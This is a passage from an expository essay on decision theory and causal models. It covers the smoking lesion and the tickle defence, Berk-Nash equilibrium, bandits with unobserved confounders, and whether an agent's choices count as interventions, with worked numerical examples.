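Below that range she takes the supplement every day, and above it she never does. (Spiegler allows for occasional slips, so there is always some data on both acts.) She wastes the most when the supplement costs 0.25, because she takes it every day and loses 0.25 each time. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a higher price reduces her total spending.

A dieter with the correct graph would not take the supplement at any positive price. Someone with an exaggerated but fixed estimate of its benefit would take it every day or never, unless that estimate exactly equalled the price. The dieter in the example settles on one day in four because her estimate of the benefit falls as she takes the supplement more often. She treats P(healthy | chemical level) as the mechanism of her health, but it depends on her own decision rule, much as the Phillips curve depended on the government's policy.

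Some wrong graphs do not produce this feedback. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports a condition from Spiegler under which it is absent. Each variable that the agent does not regard as a direct effect of its act must, in the true graph, be independent of the act, given the causes that the agent thinks the variable has. The dieter's health fails this condition because the chemical is a collider, so once its level is known, the supplement carries information about her health.

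Spiegler's 2014 working paper of the same title applies the idea to a government. Public debt rises only when the government spends freely and growth is low, but the government believes that debt causes low growth. The calculation is the same as before, with austerity in place of the supplement. If growth is high half the time and free spending is worth 0.4 to the government, it will practise austerity a quarter of the time, with no effect on growth.

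The dieter could discover her mistake by checking how often she is healthy on days when she takes the supplement. Her graph predicts 80%, but the actual figure is 50%. Her overall rate of health would not reveal the mistake, because with q at 0.25 her graph correctly predicts that she will be healthy on 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 50% of all days.

Spiegler answers that a person's causal model draws attention to some correlations and away from others, and that data on the act and the outcome together may be hard to get. This is plausible when the outcome takes years to appear. Medical researchers, for example, often judge the effect of salt by blood pressure because they can't easily observe how long people live. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a result showing that even if salt and lifespan were uncorrelated and all the variables were normally distributed, fitting the chain salt → blood pressure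 → lifespan could give an estimated correlation between salt and lifespan as high as 0.5. Spiegler's answer is less convincing when people can observe the outcome every day, such as whether they feel well.

### The best of the wrong models

Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014; journal version 2016) describes such agents more generally. The agent starts with a set of models, all of which may be wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only the models in this set that best fit the data its actions generate.

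Relative entropy measures the fit. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the probability the model gives it. It is zero when the model's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. As *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains, the average is also weighted by the agent's equilibrium behaviour, so a model can be badly wrong about an action the agent rarely takes and still fit best.

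The dieter's situation is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Her set of models contains every possible assignment of probabilities to her causal chain, and the best-fitting model uses the actual frequencies at each link. The tribe's steady state is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its set contains only the model in which the ritual is necessary, because that model fits everything the tribe sees.

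If the agent with two levers pulls one lever more than half the time, the model that favours the other lever fits better. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium, it pulls each lever half the time and considers the two models equally likely. Its behaviour therefore has a stable long-run average, although the agent never reaches a steady state in Halpern and colleagues' sense.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, however, the agent keeps its original set of models even if the best of them fits poorly, so it cannot change its mind as the Governor does.

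### When an experiment is worth its cost

The tribe could learn the truth by staying in bed once. Whether it should do so, by its own lights, depends on how sure it is and how much it cares about the future. Let x be the probability it gives to the sun's rising anyway, and suppose it values each day's utility at 0.9 of the previous day's. Performing the ritual for ever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If the tribe skips it once and the sun rises, it never has to perform it again, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the sun stays down, the tribe loses a day and resumes the ritual, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. It should therefore skip the ritual if

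100x + 81(1 − x) > 90

or if x is more than about 47%. The threshold falls as the tribe becomes more patient:

| Value of the next day relative to today | Skip the ritual once if x is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

If a tribe's x is below its threshold, its best choice according to its own beliefs is never to experiment. Halpern and colleagues' tribe puts x at zero, so it wouldn't experiment however patient it was. A tribe that thinks one missed ritual would end sunrises for good would need an x above 90% to experiment, however much it valued the future. But the tribe would learn just as much if everyone overslept and missed the ritual one morning, and nobody would have to judge that the risk was worth taking.

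An agent might also suspect that its list of models is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and colleagues represent this by assigning a probability that each act will produce something the agent can't explain, and a value to whatever the agent would do afterward. Suppose the tribe values each day at 0.9 times the day before, still thinks the ritual necessary, and gives skipping it a 10% chance of a surprise. It would take the risk only if it valued the surprise at more than 171, but the truth is worth only 100 to it. Halpern and colleagues observe that an agent will seek surprises only when its familiar options are poor, and the tribe is satisfied with 9 a day. It remains unclear how an agent should assign a value to something it can't foresee.

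The dieter's problem is different because she already tries both acts. Even if she tossed a coin every morning to decide whether to take the supplement, as a researcher would to test it, she would still conclude that it raised her chance of being healthy by 0.33 if she fitted the same graph to the results. She needs to compare her health on days with and without the supplement, but her graph gives her no reason to. Ambuehl and colleagues cite similar findings about attention. In theory, people who ignore a variable at first may never learn that it matters, and researchers have observed this among seaweed farmers.

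### Mistaken causal models in the laboratory

People often see effects where there are none, even in simple data. In a typical experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants see records of 120 patients. Of the 100 who took a medicine, 80 recovered, and of the 20 who didn't, 16 recovered. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, but the average participant concludes that the medicine works. Someone who usually takes a remedy and usually gets better will build up a similar record.

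People also accept causal stories from others. *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) found that such stories influenced participants' decisions in ways that rational theory could not explain, although responses varied because participants also built their own causal models. In an earlier version, participants saw a table of three yes-or-no variables and a suggested causal structure, either a chain or a collider, that ended with a recommended action. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the recommendation had a similar effect without any causal story, so the experiment is weak evidence that the causal structure changed people's choices.

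A 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Jindi Huang, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise, tested the dieter's dilemma directly. Anyone who fits a graph to these data and concludes that the act affects the outcome must be using the chain, and so must also believe that the act has no effect once the middle variable is held fixed. Participants' beliefs did not follow this pattern, and no mixture of graphs could account for them.

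Participants' choices moved in the directions that Spiegler's theory predicts, but by much less. The theory can predict large changes. For example, if the supplement costs 0.3, the dieter takes it on 67% of days, but if the chemical then gives the wrong signal one time in ten, the theory predicts a fall to about 6%. Real people choose less consistently than the theory predicts, and many participants thought that causal effects were only a quarter as large as they were in the data. The weak responses are therefore not surprising, but together with the results on beliefs, they suggest that people reach the dieter's answer without reasoning exactly as she does.

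Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a larger experiment with 1,080 participants, due to end in September 2026. Under the analysis plan, each participant completes 80 rounds per condition. In some conditions the act actually works through the middle variable, and the probabilities match those that the chain would imply in the misleading version. People who fit the chain should behave the same way in both versions.

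Many people can reject a wrong model when someone offers them alternatives. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) showed participants pairs of causal models of four variables. The models in each pair implied different investments, and participants could check them against 18 charts of the data. About three fifths of participants consistently rejected models that the data contradicted, mostly by checking whether a predicted correlation existed at all. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, so the remaining errors probably came from limited ability rather than lack of effort. However, these participants were given a rival model and the relevant charts, while the dieter has only her own model and doesn't think to make the comparison that would refute it.

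## Knowing the causes of one's own choice

Cheryl could not feel the potassium deficiency that made her more likely to eat bananas. If she had noticed a craving before she reached for a banana, she would already have had some evidence of the deficiency, and eating the banana would have added less. An agent that learns about the causes of its own choice may have to revise its view of what its acts are evidence of, and sometimes of which act is best.

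### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the case that decision theorists discuss most often. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and, separately, more likely to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm. Someone who would enjoy smoking a little but dreads cancer much more has to decide whether to smoke.

Suppose the lesion leads to smoking by way of an inclination, a pull towards cigarettes that a person may or may not notice. Of every 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. The inclination occurs in 80% of people with the lesion and in 5% of people without it. Of the people who have the inclination, 80% smoke. Of the people who lack it, 10% smoke. These two rates are the same with or without the lesion. That gives:

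| | Smoke | Don't smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and inclination | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Lesion, no inclination | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No lesion, inclination | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Neither | 76 | 684 | 760 |
| All | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and so do 10% of the others, whether or not they smoke. The graph is

smoking ← inclination ← lesion → cancer

Let smoking add 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtract 10. Now take someone who knows all these figures but has no idea whether she has the inclination. Of the 240 smokers, 132 have the lesion, or 55%, so a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 32%. Only 68 of the 760 non-smokers have it, about 9%, and their chance of cancer is about 14%. Hence

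E[U | smoke] = 1 − 10 × 0.32 = −2.2

E[U | don't smoke] ≈ −10 × 0.14 = −1.4

and EDT tells her not to smoke. An intervention on smoking leaves her chance of cancer at the figure for the whole population, which is 18%:

E[U | do(smoke)] = 1 − 10 × 0.18 = −0.8

E[U | do(don't smoke)] = −10 × 0.18 = −1.8

so CDT tells her to smoke.

The evidential advice seems wrong to almost everyone, because giving up cigarettes does not remove the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the problem as one of its tests, and its evidential agent, Eve, chooses not to smoke. In that version, however, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and people usually know whether they do.

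### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the calculation leaves out something the agent would know. If the lesion announced itself by some feeling, such as a tickle, she could learn about it before she acted. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The lesion affects whether she smokes only through her inclination, and she believes this.
2. She knows whether she has the inclination.
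3. Her inclination therefore screens off her act from the lesion.
4. EDT therefore gives smoking and not smoking the same chance of cancer, and agrees with CDT that she should smoke.

Smokers and non-smokers with the same inclination have the lesion at the same rate. Among people with the inclination, 128 of the 160 smokers and 32 of the 40 non-smokers have the lesion, which is 80% in both groups. Among people without the inclination, the rate is 5% in both groups.

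| What she knows | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance if she doesn't | Evidential utility of smoking | Evidential utility of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her inclination | 32% | 14% | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| That she has it | 42% | 42% | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| That she lacks it | 12% | 12% | −0.2 | −1.2 |

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and an inclination to smoke. An agent who notices this inclination in herself has evidence that she has the lesion. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence either way, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

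She also does not need to be certain whether she has the inclination. By the same method, EDT recommends smoking in this example if, before choosing, she puts the probability of having it above about 90% or below about 6%. Between those values, her act still gives her enough evidence about her inclination for EDT to recommend against smoking.

### Causes that bypass the inclination

The first premise fails if the lesion can influence the act by another route. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that the person's real choice is then whether to try to smoke. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time for people with the lesion and 50% of the time for others, and both groups are equally likely to try. Someone who succeeds has a 31%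 chance of having the lesion, up from 20%, but someone who tries still has a 20% chance. Under EDT, she should therefore try to smoke. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz agrees with this reply.

A cause that acts during deliberation is harder to deal with. Suppose the lesion produces the inclination and later also weakens resistance to it, so that 90% of inclined people with the lesion end up smoking, compared with 40% of inclined people without it:

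| People with the inclination | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 144 | 16 |
| No lesion | 16 | 24 |

Now 90% of the smokers in this group have the lesion but only 40% of the non-smokers do. Even if she knows she has the inclination, EDT values smoking at −3.6 and not smoking at −2.6, and so favours not smoking. The defence can still succeed if she tracks how her resistance changes as she deliberates, because she needs to know her state of mind just before she acts, and her first impulse may be a poor guide to that.

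*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) considers a lesion that changes people's decision rule but not their desires. People with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, while people without it follow EDT and refrain. Smoking is then a certain sign of the lesion, and people cannot tell beforehand from their desires whether they have it. With the utilities used so far, EDT values smoking at 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 and refraining at −10 × 0.1 = −1.

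Neal considers an agent who can pay to find out whether she has the lesion. Once she knows, smoking gives no further evidence about it, so she will smoke whatever the result. If accepting the test is not itself evidence of anything, being tested and then smoking has an expected utility of −0.8, minus the price of the test. Without the test, her expected utility is −1, so under EDT she should pay up to 0.2 for it. Neal considers this clearly irrational, since she could smoke now and keep the money.

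Ahmed answers a similar argument by saying that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Her acts are symptoms only before it, so different acts can be rational at the two times. This answer is consistent, but it does not make the payment look any better. Ahmed also thinks that a lesion of this kind is impossible, and it is certainly odd. A person who could tell that she was reasoning by EDT would know that she did not have the lesion, and would then have an evidential reason to smoke. The example therefore works only if people cannot tell which rule they are following.

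### Motives the agent cannot see

The second premise is that she knows her own inclination. Schwarz sees no reason why a rational agent must know this. According to decision theory, she must choose the act with the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, but she doesn't have to know what they are, just as a person can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. According to many psychological theories, hidden desires drive much of what people do.

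Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire by deliberating, because deciding to smoke would make her confident that she will smoke. Schwarz replies that she would learn of the desire too late. If she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and the evidential expected utility of not smoking is no longer defined, since one cannot condition on an event with probability zero. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

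David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, whose choices may have causes other than their beliefs and desires, or who cannot tell how strong those are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory is demanding to use. CDT, for example, requires agents to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks one should compare two theories as guides at their best, when agents have the information the theories require.

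That is a fair way to compare ideal theories, but it gives EDT no answer for the woman in the first row of the second table. She has the figures, has tried and failed to introspect, and still has to choose. CDT can recommend smoking without any information about her inclination.

### Whether rational agents could show the correlation

The problem may not even arise for rational agents. In the table, people with the lesion smoke more often, although a cigarette is worth the same to everyone. If all 1,000 people had the same utilities and information and followed the same theory, they would all make the same choice, and the lesion could not affect who smoked.

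In Sjölander's model (*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, 2026), the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. The figures must therefore come from a population that includes such people, and a rational agent can doubt whether they apply to her. If she is sure that the lesion does not influence people who reason as she does, her smoking is no evidence that she has the lesion, and she should smoke according to EDT even if she knows nothing about her inclination. But she must be sure that she is one of the people the lesion does not influence, which also requires self-knowledge.

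Schwarz describes a version in which rational people do differ. The gene in his example gives its carriers such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Suppose smoking is worth 15 to people with the lesion and 1 to everyone else, while cancer is still worth −10. People with the lesion smoke, and by either theory they are right to. Suppose also that someone without the lesion cannot tell how much smoking is worth to her. Smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion, so under EDT smoking is again worth −4 and refraining −1, and she should refrain. Under CDT, smoking is worth −0.8 and refraining −1.8, so she should smoke.

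Everyone in this story could be following EDT correctly, and the correlation would be perfect. The story requires people to act on desires whose strength they don't know. The case looks coherent to Schwarz, though he is not fully convinced. If it is, the correlation depends only on people lacking self-knowledge, not on anyone being irrational.

### Eells's version

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a version of the tickle defence that does not rely on a particular feeling. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Facts about her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle, are then all the evidence she needs. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that Eells thought a metatickle is available even where an ordinary tickle is not.

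These beliefs and desires may change as she deliberates, so it matters which ones are meant. Richard Jeffrey, who defended a similar view, said that people act on the ones they have when they finish deliberating. This covers a lesion that weakens her resistance while she deliberates, provided it does so by changing her beliefs or desires.

Brian Skyrms asked whether an evidential reasoner would ever finish deliberating. Let x be the probability she assigns to smoking as she deliberates. Skyrms assumed that x rises when smoking looks better than not smoking and falls when it looks worse, and that her act provides less evidence about her cancer risk as she becomes more certain what she will do. Suppose the difference in cancer risk between smoking and not smoking is 0.8x(1 − x), which is 20 percentage points when x is 0.5 and zero when she is certain.

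Smoking is worth as much to her as avoiding a 10-point risk of cancer, so by evidential standards refraining looks better whenever the difference in risk is larger than that, which happens when x is between about 15% and 85%. If she starts in that range, x falls to 15% and stops there, because smoking would look better again at any lower value. She ends up leaning towards refraining without settling on it. She becomes certain that she will smoke only if she starts above 85%. Huttegger presents Skyrms's argument for Newcomb's problem, but it also works here.

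Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which x need not move towards the act that looks better. The agent also feels some urgency to decide, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of her preferences, and that Eells had therefore in effect proposed a new decision theory instead of defending EDT.

Huttegger changes the other assumption. In his model, her act provides less evidence as she examines her own attitudes, whether or not she is close to a decision. At x = 15% the two acts look equally good, but she has no reason to stop thinking, because her act would still be evidence. As she thinks further, the difference in risk drops below 10 points. Smoking then looks better, even if her act still provides some evidence, and x climbs to 100%.

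The model assumes that the agent will learn through reflection nearly everything her act could reveal. Huttegger accepts that she may not, for example if she thinks someone else knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. She would then expect something other than her own reasons to influence what she does. He regards this as an uncomfortable position for any agent, including one who follows CDT. That seems right, though many people who have tried to give up smoking have probably been in this position.

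Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for realistic medical examples like the smoking lesion, because a lesion would most plausibly make people smoke by making them want to. He thinks that among everyday situations only some versions of the prisoner's dilemma divide EDT from CDT, and that EDT's advice in those versions is not obviously wrong. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains that this is part of a larger argument that EDT gives rational advice and is simpler than CDT because it does not use causal information.

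Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose she knows that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, this will be her reason. She would then learn from refraining only that she avoids bad news, which has no bearing on whether she has the lesion. Refraining would therefore not be good news, so the supposition contradicts itself. In Schwarz's version of the story, however, she cannot know that smoking would be worse news, because she doesn't know how much she wants to smoke. Schwarz adds that if one can coherently imagine a case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice, that is a problem for EDT even if nobody will ever face it.

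### When the inclination changes the best act

For the smoker, knowing her inclination makes no difference to what CDT advises. There are other problems where the inclination is the most useful thing an agent can know. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a player leans towards depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The machines can detect both, and they set their payouts accordingly. The players don't know any of this. Suppose the four possible situations are equally likely and the chances of a payout are as follows:

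| Situation | Player leans towards | First machine pays | Second machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Second | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Second | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | First | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time in the four situations, an average of 15%. Players who toss a coin win 30% of the time in every situation. Players who go against their inclination win 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time, an average of 45%.

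An inspector who assigned players to machines at random would find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, while someone who watched players choose for themselves would find a rate of 15% for both. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an agent needs both sets of records to work out that a player can win 45% of the time.

A player can combine the two as follows. Half of all players lean towards the first machine, and when they play it they win 15% of the time. Let c be the chance that the first machine would pay the other half, who lean towards the second. Random assignment gives the average over both halves, so

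0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × c = 0.30

and c is 0.45. The same calculation works for the second machine. The player can therefore work out that it pays to go against an inclination without ever learning about the drink or the lights.

The rule behind this is to choose the act with the highest value of

E[U | do(A = a), inclination = i]

where i is the inclination the player has noticed. The player treats it as an observation, like the position of the barometer's needle, and the best decision rule maps each inclination to the opposite machine.

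Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (2017), warn that learning methods based on ordinary randomised trials can do badly in such settings because they average over the hidden influences. A program that only compared the two machines' average payouts would win about 300 of 1,000 plays when it could have won about 450, and the gap would grow with more plays.

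With three machines, the calculation above would leave two unknown payouts in each equation, so the player would need more data. The player could write down which machine they are inclined to choose, then choose one at random, and compare the results separately for each inclination. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) develops policies that take the agent's initially intended action into account, and a way of randomising that lets an agent learn them.

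A policy of going against one's inclination works only while the inclination keeps its old causes. If experienced players came to feel drawn to whichever machine they now expected to pay, they could no longer infer the situation from that feeling, and going against it would do no better than they did before learning the trick. The casino might also notice the policy and change the payouts.

The smoker and the gambler can both use their inclination as evidence about a hidden state that also influences the outcome. For the smoker, that evidence shifts the value of both acts by the same amount, so smoking stays better by 1. For the gambler, it raises the value of one act and lowers that of the other:

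| | If inclined to smoke, or to play the first machine | If not inclined to smoke, or inclined to play the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| Don't smoke | −4.2 | −1.2 |
| Play the first machine | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Play the second machine | 0.45 | 0.15 |

By the measure used for the mouse, knowing the inclination is worth nothing to a smoker who follows CDT and 0.15 to the gambler. It has positive value for a smoker who follows EDT, because it stops her from giving up a harmless pleasure.

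The casino is therefore not a counterexample to CDT, whose formula also conditions on anything the agent has observed. It shows why the agent should include its inclination among those observations. Ordinary players always follow their inclination, so EDT cannot use their records to estimate the expected utility of going against it. That estimate has to come from an experiment or a causal model.

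### Personal decision theory

An inclination is only one of the things an agent might know about itself. Sjölander considers the extreme case, defining an agent as one particular setting of all the background factors that determine what happens to a person, such as genes, tastes and luck. Given those factors, each act has a definite result. U(a, e) is the utility that an agent with background factors e would get if an intervention made it perform act a. Under Sjölander's personal decision theory (PDT), the agent should choose the act for which its own model predicts the highest U(a, e).

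By contrast, he defines CDT as choosing the act that would give the population the highest average utility if everyone performed it. Suppose that 70% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, while the reverse is true of the other 30%. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits them and the average is 1.

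Sjölander compares theories by asking which one a policymaker should promote, if education or regulation could make the whole population follow it. He makes two assumptions. The first is that people's models are correct, at least in the parts that their theory uses. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose, which Sjölander notes can fail when someone predicts their choices. He then proves three theorems:

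- Everyone who follows EDT performs the same act, and so does everyone who follows CDT.
- CDT does at least as well on average as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, and therefore at least as well as EDT.
- PDT does at least as well on average as any theory whatever.

The last proof relies on the fact that, under PDT, each agent gets the highest utility that any of its available acts would bring. No theory can give any agent more than that, so none can give a higher average utility.

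The result's first assumption is very strong, which limits how interesting the result is. For PDT, a correct model means that each agent knows exactly what would happen to it under each act. Almost everyone would agree that such an agent should pick the act with the better result. In the casino, a player with a correct model would know before each play which machines were about to pay. If the machines' payouts were independent in each situation, this player would win about 54% of the time. A rule based on the inclination alone could win at most 45% of the time.

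The theorem doesn't apply to people who are often wrong about which group they belong to. Suppose everyone in the population of 70% and 30% has the same chance of judging their group correctly. If that chance is 90%, the average utility under PDT is 0.9. If it is 60%, the average is 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 they would get if they followed CDT and all smoked. PDT has the advantage only if people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

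How PDT differs from CDT also depends on how CDT is defined. Sjölander suspects that some authors already had the individual's own utility in mind, though he found no clear statement of this. In Lewis's version, the agent weighs hypotheses about how its own outcomes depend on its acts. An agent that knew everything about itself would give all the weight to the true hypothesis and choose as PDT advises. Sjölander sees little sense in distinguishing evidential from causal utility once everything about the agent is fixed, so EDT would give the same advice. The tickle defence requires much less self-knowledge for the same agreement, since the smoker only needs to know her inclination.

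### Acting for a favourable sign

People sometimes seem to choose an act because it would be a good sign. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after physical exercise. Some heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Keeping an arm in cold water does not make the heart healthier, but the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. Most denied trying to change it.

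The denials fit the tickle defence well. A student who knows that she is holding out in order to look healthy can't treat her endurance as evidence of a healthy heart, because she would have held out whether or not her heart was healthy. Her endurance can reassure her only if she doesn't notice her motive. Quattrone and Tversky called this self-deception, and their experiment suggests that real people can have the hidden motives that cause trouble for the defence's second premise.

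Another possible explanation is that students who expected exercise to make the cold easier to bear felt less pain as a result, in which case they were not choosing a favourable sign. This explanation is less likely to apply to a second experiment, in which students were more willing to vote in an imaginary election if they were told that turnout among people like themselves would decide it, although a single vote had the same effect either way. But these students only said what they would do. The cold-water effect also needs a direct replication with a larger group, because 38 people are too few to show how common it is.

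Neal suspects that people are most likely to act to get a favourable sign when they don't know what connects the act with the outcome. He draws on Shafir and Tversky (1992), who found that some people who are uncertain about a situation choose as if they could influence things that are already settled. On this view, a person who would smoke after learning about the lesion might still behave like Eve if she had heard only that smokers get cancer more often and that smoking isn't the cause. An experiment could test this by telling only some participants exactly how the sign and the outcome are connected.

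## Whether an agent can treat its choice as an intervention, or predict it

The casino player who goes against an inclination treats the inclination as evidence and the final choice as an intervention. But the final choice also has causes, such as having read about the trick or being stubborn. An intervention is supposed to override such causes, and it is far from obvious that anyone's decisions do that.

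### The argument that choices are interventions

Schwarz explains Glymour and Meek's idea with an experiment. Suppose people who care about their health tend to take a certain product. In the experiment, the treatment group takes it because the experimenter pays them to, and the payment has nothing to do with how much they care about their health, so taking the product is no evidence that someone in that group is especially concerned about it.

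Glymour and Meek think that an agent can regard its own decision much as the experimenter regards the payment. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When an agent deliberates, its decision sets its act, in place of whatever would otherwise have determined it.
2. A decision of this kind is independent of everything it does not affect.
3. Learning that it has set its act in this way therefore tells the agent only about the act's effects.
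4. The evidential formula, applied to "I set my act to a", then gives the same result as the causal formula.

In Cheryl's case, conditioning on "I eat a banana" counts against eating it, while conditioning on "I set myself to eat a banana" favours eating it, as the causal formula does. On this view, followers of EDT and CDT can share one formula and one standard of rationality, and they disagree only about whether the act is an intervention. Schwarz notes that Pearl and Hitchcock have both endorsed the proposal.

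The argument conflates the claim that choices really are interventions with the claim that an agent gets good advice by treating them as interventions. The second claim can be true even when the first is false.

Take the barometer again. Suppose its owner has joints that ache when the pressure is low, and that the ache makes him fidget, though he has never noticed the connection. He pushes the needle down on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days. Over a thousand days that gives:

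| | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pushes the needle | 275 | 160 | 58% |
| He leaves it alone | 725 | 40 | 6% |

His push is not an intervention, because it shares a cause with the storm. But if he wonders whether to stop pushing the needle to avoid storms, he gets the right answer by treating his push as an intervention. The chance of a storm is 20% whichever way somebody sets the needle, so stopping would not make a storm less likely.

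The causal formula's 20% is the right guide to what pushing the needle will bring about, but he would go wrong if he used it to forecast whether a storm will follow. Having pushed the needle, he must decide whether to carry the umbrella, which is worth carrying if the chance of a storm is above 25%. If he relies on the 20% and ignores what his own fidgeting reveals, he leaves the umbrella at home and loses 2.3 on average, whereas he would lose 1 by carrying it.

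Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about something it does not affect. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, notes that step 2 can fail for an agent with "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about a variable downstream of the choice. Suppose a householder's alarm rings if there is a burglary or if she presses the test button, and a completely reliable forecaster has told her that it will ring tonight. Burglars come on 1% of nights. If she presses the button, that explains the ringing, so the chance of a burglary stays at 1%. If she does not press it, a burglary is certain. Pressing the button is therefore evidence against a burglary, although it does nothing to prevent one.

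Before she chooses, the chance she should give to a burglary depends on how likely she thinks she is to press the button. She should put it at about 2% if she thinks she is 99% likely to press, and at about 99% if she thinks she is 1% likely to. Under Lewis's version of CDT, an agent weighs hypotheses by their probabilities before the act, so she would need to predict her own choice here. Few people have forecasters like this one, and without such evidence step 2 is much safer.

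Statisticians face a more practical form of the question when they use a causal model to advise someone. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start with models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, then look for assumptions, mainly about symmetry, that would justify treating an action as an intervention. Statisticians therefore need to justify this treatment in each application. For example, a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug might depend on symptoms that nobody recorded, and then records of past prescriptions don't show what would happen if the doctor prescribed it to everyone.

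### How people reason about their own choices

Whether people treat their choices as interventions is a separate question from whether they are right to. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) suggest that people do. On their account, a person deciding what to do builds a simplified causal model and imagines intervening on it.

Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* reports four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario instead of the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. This result distinguishes the theory that people treat their choices as interventions from a simple rule of choosing whatever goes with good outcomes. In the other two, participants drew similar inferences from choices and from interventions.

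*Decision Making via Graphical Models* uses grey hair as an example. Grey hair is evidence that a person is over fifty, but nobody expects to become older by dyeing their hair grey. The chapter also describes evidence that people use causal knowledge when they choose. If they believe that C causes E, they expect that changing E won't affect C. They prefer stronger causes when they want to bring something about, and they change their decisions when they change their minds about the causal structure, in ways that the observed associations alone don't explain. People who deliberate also make different and better choices than people who respond at once.

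These results support a claim about psychology, but they leave open whether people's choices are in fact independent of the hidden causes in the scenario. The students who held their arms in cold water for longer are exceptions to the pattern. People also switch between the perspectives of an agent and an observer. Someone deciding whether to wear a sweater sees the choice as open, while an observer can see that the temperature outside partly causes it. The chapter suggests that uncertainty about which perspective to take may underlie self-deception.

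### Putting the decision into the model

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for decades that an agent's acts should have no causes in the agent's own decision model. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he keeps much of that view but adds the decision to the model's graph. He distinguishes the act from the decision situation that causes it, which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention. A reflexive model is one that includes the decision situation as a variable.

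He introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She gets the money if a brain scanner detects the intention, whether or not she then drinks the toxin. Suppose she would pay $500 to avoid the illness.

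At noon, drinking costs her $500 and gains her nothing, because the scan is over. If she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink. Spohn replies that this reasoning assumes that she will decide only at noon. If she decides before midnight, the graph is

reward ← scan ← decision → drinking → illness

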